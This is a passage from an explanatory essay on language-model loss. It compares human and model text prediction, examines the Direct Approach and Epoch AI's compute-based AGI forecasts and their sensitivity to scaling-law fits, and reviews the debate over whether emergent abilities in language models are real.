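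People came out worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is much less reliable than the accuracy result, and it could be too high or too low. With only about ten draws per text, the method tends to miss tokens that people consider likely and GPT-2 does not, which makes human loss look too low. In tests on models whose true loss was known, this error was up to 0.5 bits. Other problems make human loss look too high. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the 11 options were coarse. A player who says 99% and is right only nine times in ten will also score badly, however well they know English. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that such poor calibration probably explains part of the high human perplexity.

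After peer review, Roger wrote that the original version had slightly overstated the results. He was now less sure about the comparison with GPT-2 small but still confident that people do far worse than models with one or two billion parameters. The word "superhuman" may also mislead here, because Go programs were called that after beating people who had trained for years, and nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to substantially larger ones.

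### Newer comparisons

The most recent human experiment used characters instead of tokens. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) had 184 volunteers play Shannon's game on sentences from news articles published after the tested models' training cutoffs. The volunteers saw the first 70 characters of each sentence and guessed the rest one character at a time. Their guesses gave an upper estimate of 1.20 bits per character. On the same sentences, Google's Gemma 3 had a loss of 0.98 with one billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion.

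The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models saw capital letters and punctuation, which the players did not, and the 1.20 figure doesn't account for the players' knowledge of when they were likely to be right. The guesses also imply a minimum human loss of about 0.60 bits per character, since a player who guesses in order of likelihood can give the second guess a probability of at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3 and so on. The larger Gemma's 0.72 lies between 0.60 and 1.20. But to reach the minimum, a player would have to know in advance how many guesses each character would take, so the model almost certainly did better than these players could have.

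The choice of which players to count matters more. Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded 30 suspiciously good sessions because some volunteers had reported that they could look up the sentences online. They then dropped the worst 65% of the rest, reasoning that many volunteers were not trying hard. Without this second cut, the human figure is 1.83. Keeping only the best tenth lowers it to 0.33, well below any model, but such a strict cut may select for luck or undetected cheating more than skill. The experiment supports a claim about ordinary and fairly good players, but it can't establish the limit of human ability.

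Much of the models' advantage seems to come from memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews experiments in which people read more slowly at words they did not expect. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. The relationship then reversed, because newer models predicted many words better than readers did. Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to the models' factual knowledge. A reader who has forgotten where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo", but a model trained on trillions of words probably can. The mismatch is especially large for proper names, and it grows with model size.

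The other part of their explanation is memory for the text itself. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities near 100%, while people predict them much less accurately. The short Ukrainian sentences gave models little chance to use this memory. The models' lead may well be greater on long documents, since the losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured were still falling at thousands of characters of context. Reading time is an indirect measure of prediction, and Oh and Linzen call the evidence about factual knowledge preliminary. Still, their account fits the pattern in which models gain most from names, facts and repetition.

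A model can also predict text better than people without predicting it as they do. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used a dataset in which at least 100 people had supplied the next word for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Larger models matched the human answers better, but even the best-matching model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three-quarters of people chose. This doesn't conflict with the models' lower loss on real text, because the comparison was with people's guesses and not with what an author wrote. It does mean that a model could match a person's average loss by getting quite different words right.

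### Prediction and writing

Matthew Barnett, who later worked on the Direct Approach, objected that Shlegeris and colleagues' comparison was misleading because we build language models to compete with people at writing. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating human players, most of us would call it human-level once it played as well as they did, even if it couldn't predict their next muscle movement. Barnett preferred to define human level as the loss at which a judge can no longer reliably tell a long generated passage from one written by a person.

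Shlegeris and his co-authors replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the task the models are trained to do. For them, the interesting result was that GPT-2 small could do this task well while writing much worse than a person. They explained that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, even when the choice, such as "that's" or "that is", hardly affects the meaning.

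The two standards also penalise different mistakes. A model that contradicts itself once a page may have almost the same loss as one that never does, but a judge needs to notice only one contradiction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, pointed out that if human writing is the standard of perfection, people succeed by definition and no model could ever be better than they are. A model could still become indistinguishable from people, which would be a more useful milestone than human-level loss for anyone interested in replacing writers. But Barnett's objection doesn't change the experimental result on the narrower question of who predicts text better.

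### What follows for AGI

GPT-3 scored 56% against 29% for the people in the experiment, which is enough to satisfy Kokotajlo's condition even if the comparisons with smaller models are uncertain. GPT-3 was not a human-level AGI, so predicting ordinary web text better than those people did doesn't require AGI. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AGI will arrive when a model's loss falls below the human figure.

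This also counts against a strong version of the pretraining thesis. In his reply to Kokotajlo, Branwen took the thesis to imply that a model needs roughly human-level logic, causal reasoning and world knowledge to match human loss. He conceded that a model with human loss but without those abilities would refute it, and defended it by denying that GPT-3 had reached human loss. That defence now looks very weak. He could still argue that people would predict better than models on texts full of riddles and complicated cause and effect. GPT-3 did fall well short of people on LAMBADA, a test of predicting single words that depend on broad context, although the test includes only words that people could guess. If people did predict such texts better, that would show that the abilities he cares about have little influence on the average loss over ordinary text.

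A model could plausibly make many mistakes of understanding and still predict text better than people, because it has learned more names and estimates more accurately how often each word occurs. In Branwen's ice-cream sentence, failing to work out whether "he" or "she" comes next raises the loss by about 0.014 bits per character. The gap between the Ukrainian players and the larger Gemma model was about 0.48 bits per character, more than 30 times as much.

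Kokotajlo's further expectation that later models will have massive blind spots doesn't follow. If a model passes people without general intelligence, that shows human-level loss doesn't guarantee general intelligence, but it provides no evidence about what happens at lower losses. Nor is it evidence against the claim that a model would need general intelligence to get very close to the entropy of text, because people are far from that point. On the Ukrainian sentences, the larger model's loss was roughly 40% below the human figure, and the true entropy can be no higher than the model's loss. People can reason well and still predict text poorly, so their loss was never a good guide to the loss at which a model would learn to reason.

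## How have forecasters turned loss into a date for AGI?

To get from loss to a date, a forecaster needs a target loss, a curve relating loss to compute, and an estimate of how quickly developers will be able to afford more compute. The earliest forecasts based the target on estimates of how well people predict text. A later method, the Direct Approach, bases it on the length of text over which a model can pass for a person.

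### Extrapolating to human-level loss

In the 2020 discussion of GPT-3, Branwen guessed that people's loss was about 0.86 nats per token, half of GPT-3's 1.73. OpenAI had fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048, so he calculated that halving GPT-3's loss would take about 2.2 million times its compute. The largest AI projects had been doubling their compute every 3.4 months. At that rate, one of them would use that much compute around 2027, which he thought a little unlikely. He also tried a slower trend, in which the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, so a human-level model would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020 but $1 billion by 2038.

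The target was probably far too low. By Liu's conversion, 0.86 nats per token is about 0.28 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lower estimate for the entropy of English. No amount of compute would reach the target on the later curve from Hoffmann and colleagues, which levels off at 1.69 nats per token. GPT-3 already predicted web text better than the people in later experiments, so both dates were for a milestone that it had probably passed.

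In a 2021 essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett extrapolated loss over time, without modeling compute. Barnett fitted a straight line to the record results on each of several standard text collections and calculated when it would fall to 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower estimate. The median crossing date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, but the character-level Penn Treebank gave 2034. Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

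Changing the target to anything between 0.4 and 0.8 moved the dates by only a few years. The straight line was a bigger problem, because it eventually falls below zero and loss can't be negative. "Human-level" was also a misleading name for the target. Barnett used it to mean the entropy of text, which only a perfect predictor could reach, and acknowledged that such a model would technically be superhuman.

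Under the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, reaching human level takes infinite compute if human level means the irreducible loss E. Barnett instead placed human level slightly above E, which required working out how far above.

### How long can a model pass for a person?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a kind of Turing test. A judge reads a text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model imitates people, the more text the judge needs. Barnett and Besiroglu call this amount the model's k-performance. For example, if a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250. Hardly any games last that long, so the program presumably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

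The derivation starts with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write each token. Suppose that at some point in a text, people would write "however" 2% of the time and the model would write it 4% of the time. If the next token is "however", the judge doubles the odds that the model wrote the text. Each token multiplies the odds by the model's probability of writing it divided by people's. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge can add up the evidence token by token, in nats.

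When a person wrote the text, the average evidence per token in favour of the person is

average of ln(human probability / model probability) = L − H

where L is the model's loss and H is the entropy of the text. This is the same divergence that cost the forecaster 0.53 bits per flip for treating a biased coin as fair. If E really is the entropy of text, the judge gains evidence at a rate equal to the reducible loss, L − E.

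The judge begins with even odds, whose logarithm is 0, and stops at odds of 10 to 1, whose logarithm is about 2.3. The number of tokens this takes is roughly

T ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

With a reducible loss of 0.1 nats per token, the ideal judge needs about 23 tokens on average. Some tokens point towards the wrong answer, so the odds go up and down before they cross the threshold.

Real judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person draws the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, dividing each piece of evidence by a constant s, the slowdown factor. The average result is the same if the person misses most of the evidence and notices one piece in every s. A human judge therefore needs

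T ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. To turn this into a forecast, someone has to choose a task and a length of text. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, chose scientific research, because automating it would probably transform the economy, and based the length on a typical scientific paper. The formula then gives the reducible loss at which a model could pass for a scientist over that length, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

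### A worked example

Liu applied the method to GPT-4. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the original scaling law becomes

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). With an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 has a reducible loss of about 0.136 nats per token. Assuming a slowdown factor of 10, a human judge needs

T ≈ 10 × 2.3 / 0.136 ≈ 170 tokens

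which is about 150 words. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, or 27 times as many, so the reducible loss has to be 27 times smaller. Because the exponent on compute is only 0.154, compute has to grow by a factor of 27^(1/0.154), or about 2 billion.

Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, which puts the price of the larger model at $2×10¹⁶, or about 200 years of world GDP. Even if the world spent half its output on the project and the economy grew by 2% a year, paying for it would take 110 years. Liu concluded that the first AGI would need something beyond scaling up GPT, such as better data or a better architecture.

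### Why Epoch AI's date is so much earlier

Two billion times GPT-4's compute is 4×10³⁴ FLOP. In 2023 Barnett, one of the method's inventors, gave a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a range that includes Liu's discouraging example. Yet the published results of Epoch AI's forecasting model, which is built on the Direct Approach, give a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2084.

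Much of the gap is economic. Liu's bill of 200 years of GDP assumes that compute stays as expensive as it was for GPT-4 and that algorithms don't improve. Epoch AI assumes that developers will spend more, that chips will become cheaper for the work they do, and that better algorithms will get the same result from less compute. We can apply its central assumptions to Liu's requirement over fifteen years:

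- Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million and roughly triples each year until it nears a limit. The middle estimate of that limit is 0.14% of world output, or about $165 billion, which is 2,700 times the starting amount.
- Algorithms for image recognition have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. After a typical discount for the difference between those algorithms and the ones that matter here, the rate is about 1.8, which comes to nearly 10,000 over fifteen years.
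- Chips designed more specifically for AI add a factor of about 30.

Together, these give a factor of about 800 million. General improvements in chips would need to contribute only another factor of two or three for a developer to be able to afford the equivalent of Liu's training run by the late 2030s.

The other large difference is that Epoch AI adjusts the requirement itself. It uses a median slowdown factor of 53 and a central text length of about 21,000 tokens. Compared with Liu's example, its slower judges lower the requirement by about as much as its longer texts raise it. With the original scaling law, the required compute is about 2×10³⁴ FLOP. But Epoch AI regards this figure as an upper bound, so it moves the estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the requirement by a factor of about 400, to about 5×10³¹ FLOP. It is reasonable to expect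 the true requirement to be below an upper bound, but the Direct Approach does not determine how far below.

The date also depends on trends that Epoch AI has revised. In October 2023, it raised its estimate of annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, after deciding to use the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. This revision was not based on new evidence about loss or what a model can do at a given loss.

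### Does being indistinguishable imply competence?

The Direct Approach's central premise is that a model must be at least as competent as an expert if no judge can distinguish its work from the expert's. If the model's papers contained mistakes that scientists don't make, a judge could use those mistakes to identify it. In a similar example from Barnett and Besiroglu, a model writes long, original programs that resemble the ones people share online in every relevant way, including whether they run, so it is hard to deny that the model can program.

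Perfect imitation is sufficient for competence but not necessary, since a Go program can play brilliantly and still be easy to distinguish from a person, so the method is supposed to give an upper bound. The bound could be very loose because, as Yudkowsky argued, predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A less capable model might do equally good science if it could take notes, run code and correct its mistakes.

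Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute. The forecast depends on the scaling law continuing to hold and on several simplifying assumptions about judges and language. Sempere found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but thought the paper should make it clearer that the forecast is conditional.

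The premise is strongest when the judge is ideal, but the calculation uses a human judge, and a worse judge leads to an earlier forecast. Replacing Liu's slowdown factor of 10 with Epoch AI's 53 cuts the required compute by a factor of about 50,000, even though the quality of a model's research doesn't depend on who reads it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published an explanation of the method in 2024, defends the adjustment on the grounds that what matters is the quality of AI's work from a human perspective. That may be right for fiction. But reviewers could mistake a model's paper about a new drug for a scientist's work, and the paper still wouldn't be useful if the drug didn't cure people.

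This matters because papers describe events outside the text. Barnett accepted that research involves devising experiments and collecting data, but argued that a genuinely good paper presumably results from doing these things properly. However, a model could invent plausible results. An ideal judge would notice because it would know what the experiment should have shown, but a person reading only the paper might not. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge could repeat the experiment, but then a slowdown factor measured on people who only read text would no longer apply.

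The argument for competence also works only if the human texts come from competent people. In the 2021 essay, Barnett pointed out that if someone asks a perfect imitator of internet text for a proof of a famous conjecture, the most realistic continuation may be a crank's failed proof, even if a correct proof exists.

### The judge's slowdown factor

The required compute is extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor, s. Under the original scaling law, required compute is proportional to s^(−6.5), so doubling s reduces it by a factor of about 90. Epoch AI had no reliable data on s, so it polled its own staff. The resulting distribution has a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Raising s from the lower value to the higher one reduces the required compute by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

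Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would reward them for speed and for being right about nine times in ten, then compare how much text the volunteers needed with how much an ideal judge would need. The experiment could also use several kinds of text to test whether the slowdown factor is constant, as the method assumes.

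Liu pointed out that the experimenters can't calculate how quickly an ideal judge would decide, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write each text. A phrase such as "technically fork" may never occur in a collection of human writing, but its true probability isn't zero. Liu suggested having people tell two language models apart instead, since the experimenters can calculate both models' probabilities exactly. However, how slowly people tell two models apart may differ from how slowly they tell a model from a person.

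Liu also made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after each side had written about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The scaling law implies that an ideal judge would gain about 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the slowdown factor is between 5 and 14. However, the game used several different models, and its players could ask questions, while the judge in the Direct Approach only reads. Even if the estimate is right, the difference between 5 and 14 changes the required compute by a factor of about 800.

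Barnett suggested a more informal check. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not for a short blog post should choose a slowdown factor of at least 10 but less than 50. This is a useful way to understand the curves, but it measures whether the model's text is coherent rather than whether a judge can tell that a model wrote it, and coherent text can still be easy to recognise as a model's work.

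Sempere doubted that human judgment should be described as slow, because people who knew they were updating too slowly could update faster. They probably also make errors, treating some evidence for a human author as evidence for a model. Sempere also worried that a model might be almost impossible to identify most of the time but occasionally produce something that gives it away, as image generators did with badly drawn hands.

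Such rare mistakes can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that, at each token, it has a one in 1,000 chance of writing something no person would write. Its loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per token above the entropy. By the formula, with a slowdown factor of 10, a human judge needs 23,000 tokens to identify the model. But anyone who recognises such a mistake will catch the model after about 1,000 tokens on average.

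The discrepancy arises because loss measures how well the model predicts human writing, while a judge catches a model by reading the model's writing. Evidence accumulates at different rates in the two cases. Liu notes that the formula treats these rates as approximately equal, which is justified when the model is close enough to human. For a model with rare but obvious faults, the supposed upper bound on compute may be too low.

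### From internet text to science

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general text, but the target is a scientific paper. Barnett and Besiroglu knew of this mismatch, and Epoch AI says it tried to account for it when choosing the other inputs. A reader of Barnett's summary of the method raised another problem, which is that developers may already have used nearly all the available scientific papers. Additional training data would then mostly come from elsewhere, and the average loss could keep falling with little improvement in science.

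*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) examined models trained on very different collections, including some made up entirely of code and others with no code. It reports that a model's loss on its training text and its loss on other text are related by a shifted power law, meaning a power law with a constant subtracted from each loss. A forecaster could therefore estimate how loss on scientific papers falls as general loss falls. If the reducible loss on papers were twice as high as on general text at every level of compute, reaching a given reducible loss on them would take about 90 times as much compute under the original law.

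The derivation also treats language as a stationary ergodic process. Roughly, this means that the statistics of a text don't change as it goes on, and that any one text, if long enough, is representative of all texts. Under this assumption, the judge's evidence from a single document builds up at the average rate for the whole collection. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is not like this but consider it a useful approximation. For scientific papers, it could hide differences between sections. A model might imitate introductions almost perfectly while its results sections remain easy to spot as machine-written, and the average over both would underestimate how hard it is to write the results.

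Sempere wondered whether the assumption fails for papers that contain new discoveries, since a model cannot have seen future texts during training. Another critic argued that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so the method might measure only the ability to restate existing knowledge coherently. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that the method was meant to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts. Models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote original poetry, so imitating a type of text seemed to teach them the skills needed to write it.

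The reply does show that imitation can produce new text, but a discovery has to be true as well as new. Even an excellent imitator of published papers would mostly write ordinary ones, because most papers are ordinary. That might be enough to transform the economy if the papers were cheap to produce and their results were real, but it would fall short of matching the best scientists.

### What changes with a different scaling law?

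The analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues of the Chinchilla data gave a higher irreducible loss than the original, and also a much steeper decline in the part above it:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponent on data is 0.3658, compared with 0.2849 in the original fit. If a developer again divides compute C optimally, the reducible loss becomes about 2709/C^0.178. GPT-4's text would now pass as human for about 275 tokens instead of 170. Training a model to pass for the length of Liu's paper-length text, about 4,600 tokens, would take 1.4×10³² FLOP, nearly 300 times less than before. At Liu's prices, the cost falls from 200 years of world GDP to less than one year.

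Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs that used very little data for the size of the model, because their losses were unusually high. Including them makes the decline even steeper. The figures below give the compute, in FLOP, that a model needs to pass as human for 4,600 tokens at odds of 10 to 1.

| Scaling law | Ideal judge (s = 1) | s = 10 | s = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.3×10⁴¹ | 4×10³⁴ | 8×10²⁹ |
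| Besiroglu and colleagues | 6×10³⁷ | 1.4×10³² | 1.2×10²⁸ |
| The same, with the five excluded runs | 9×10³⁵ | 7×10³⁰ | 1.4×10²⁷ |

So the required compute varies by a factor of about 10¹⁴ for the same length of text. Changing the length widens the range further. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and under the original law the longer text requires about 10¹³ times as much compute as the shorter one.

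Convergence Analysis tested how such changes affect the date. Varying the slowdown factor and the length of text within ranges that seemed plausible could move the median a few decades later. It never moved the median earlier than 2025, because the model accounts for the fact that training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Convergence Analysis then put the new scaling law into a separate version of the calculation that Epoch AI had released as code. The predicted date was earlier with the new law, and much earlier when the five excluded runs were included. The code and the interactive model use different assumptions, so these results show the direction of the change but not what Epoch AI's own median would become.

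The original paper overstated its precision. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent reconstruction from a published graph that gave a range about 0.045 wide, which supports the wider estimate.

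Better fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted different versions of the scaling law to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and extended each curve to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the set. For each set, they found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's choice but gave different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. The estimates differed by factors ranging from 14 to 146.

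Part of this came about because the standard method failed to find the best fit, but Mlodozeniec and Frei also showed that the problem can persist even when the fit is nearly perfect. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of about 75. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further than they did. One of the main experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues used between 6×10¹⁸ and 3×10²¹ FLOP, so Liu's 4×10³⁴ is about ten trillion times its upper end.

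At that distance, the reducible loss is also very small. A model needs to reach 0.005 nats per token to pass for 4,600 tokens with a slowdown factor of 10. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E is 0.03, six times as large, so a developer who trained such a model could not confirm that it had reached the target by measuring its total loss. Similarly, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough compute, almost all the remaining loss is irreducible, so every reasonable choice of model size gives nearly the same result and extrapolating the law is no longer useful.

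The method has a more basic problem if E is higher than the true entropy of text. Suppose 0.01 nats per token of E comes from a regularity in language that transformers can't learn. An ideal judge could use that regularity to identify the model after about 230 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 could do so after about 2,300. No amount of compute would then let a model write a 4,000-word paper that could pass as human-written, so the method would give no upper bound. When a critic raised the difference between E and entropy, Barnett agreed that the two might not be equal but saw no fundamental problem as long as the models were flexible enough. However, the method requires such precision that even a small limitation in the models would matter.

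### What happened to the Direct Approach?

Barnett replied to critics that most of their points were correct but not devastating. The Direct Approach was meant to improve on Bio Anchors, an influential forecast that estimates the compute needed by comparison with the brain and evolution. Barnett wrote that the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but thought the existing models were probably even worse.

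Barnett and Besiroglu argued that experiments could test the method before AGI arrived, which is an advantage over forecasts that make no intermediate predictions. Researchers could measure the slowdown factor. They could also use the method to predict the compute needed to master tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and compare the predictions with the amounts that programs had actually used. But an accurate prediction for chess would not settle how long a convincing text has to be before its author counts as a scientist, and that choice alone can change the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude.

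Epoch AI revised its forecasting model several times in 2023 and January 2024, then disabled the interactive version in March 2024, the last update it recorded. The new scaling law came out the following month, and Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to include it in the model. The published model still uses the constants from 2022, so its median of 2029 doesn't reflect Epoch's own correction. Epoch doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the method, but it seems to have stopped maintaining the forecast.

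They also didn't treat the model's output as their own prediction. Epoch AI warned that the model illustrates what happens if past trends continue. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%, which is much more cautious than a median of 2029. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the new scaling law, gave even more cautious timelines of 2045 or later.

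Meanwhile, developers began improving models by using more computation when the model is answering. Snell (2026) gives a reason for this in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, writing that with pretraining alone, performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves far too slowly to become good at a practical scale. Snell's claim fits Liu's expectation that AGI would need more than a scaled-up GPT. The change also makes the Direct Approach harder to use, because loss curves leave out the gains from computation used during answering. In principle, a forecaster could count these gains as better algorithms, but Epoch AI based its rate of algorithmic progress on image recognition.

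## Does lower loss reliably bring better performance on tasks?

The Direct Approach doesn't use test scores, but a simpler way to use a loss curve is to assume a model with lower loss will also do better on downstream tasks such as arithmetic, exams and programming. Researchers have tried to turn this assumption into downstream scaling laws, formulas fitted to predict test scores from loss. These formulas work well in some settings and fail in others, partly because loss is an average.

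### What the average hides

Loss gives every token the same weight. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text depends on knowing spelling, grammar, common phrases or names, and only a few tokens require working something out. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum, and two models have the following losses in nats per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on digits in answers | 0.105 | 2.303 |
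| Loss on all other tokens | 2.0000 | 1.9978 |
| Average loss | 1.9981 | 1.9981 |
| Probability of the right digit | 90% | 10% |
| Three-digit answers entirely correct | 73% | 0.1% |

Model B can't add, so it chooses digits at random. It has the same loss as the other model, which can add, because it predicts everything else about 0.1% better, perhaps by predicting a few more surnames correctly.

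Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, express the problem as a formula. The probability that a model gives the right answer y to a question x is

p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x))

where ℓ(y|x) is the model's total loss on that answer. Pretraining loss is a good guide to ℓ only if the losses on different kinds of text fall together. If the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises.

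Weighting the tokens differently can recover much of the lost information. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that openly available models with the same loss per character could score quite differently on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They then trained a small scoring component to weight each token in 550 sample texts so that the weighted loss would match the models' known scores. Weights fitted mainly to smaller models predicted the scores of larger ones with a typical error of roughly three percentage points. However, the method can't find the right tokens for an ability that no model has shown, because it learns the weights from existing models' scores.

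### Are sudden gains in ability real?

By 2022, several research groups had noticed that scores on some tasks stayed near chance as models grew and then rose abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores then rose sharply at about 2×10²² FLOP, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly, but only at about 10²³ FLOP.

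Scores that stayed flat as models grew also turned out to be weak evidence that language models could not gain an ability. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later did better than chance without the major changes they had proposed.

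*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of a point on a k-token answer is roughly pᵏ. This assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the approximation is good enough to show what happens. Suppose the answer has ten tokens, and each increase in scale halves the loss on them.

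| Loss per answer token (nats) | Each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. But on a test of 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, and the ability would seem to appear abruptly over the next few steps. janus used the same arithmetic to explain how a slightly more reliable model could suddenly finish a 100-step task.

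Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they asked many more questions, even the small models got answers exactly right more often than chance would predict. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities previously labelled emergent appeared under either exact-match scoring or a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for a near miss. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

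Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer fell even while scores stayed flat. They thought the scoring method didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because scores also jumped on classification tasks that don't require long answers. They also couldn't predict from the loss at what scale the jump would come.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question whether counting wrong digits measures arithmetic ability. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, where performance jumped even under measures that give partial credit. And users often care whether the whole output is right, since a program with one wrong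 token may not run. In those cases usefulness does jump, even though the underlying improvement was smooth.

Du and colleagues found jumps in performance that the length of the answer can't explain. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on twelve English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same pretraining loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all exam questions or math word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

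The exam questions have four options, so a correct answer needs only one choice. Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. A reading test with the same multiple-choice format improved from the start, so they suggest that the exam questions improved later because they are harder. The threshold is useful for understanding models trained on their text, but another tokenizer or mixture of text would give a different number. Because scores were flat at losses above 2.2, no one could have found the threshold by extrapolating from them.

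Chance may also explain some of the abruptness. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several scales, changing only the random starting point. Near the scale where an ability appeared, the runs split into those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, and the proportion that had learned it rose smoothly with scale. Most published curves have one model at each size, so a curve can jump simply because one model happened to learn the task and the next smaller one didn't.

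Other experiments suggest that competition between kinds of text can cause a jump. Gu and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, mixed short synthetic biographies into a large collection of web pages. When the biographies made up too small a share, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share or a critical model size, they abruptly began to learn the facts. The change appeared in the loss on the biographies, so it didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to models' limited capacity, which training divides among the kinds of text. Their result somewhat supports nostalgebraist's worry that abilities needed for only a tiny share of tokens might arrive very late.

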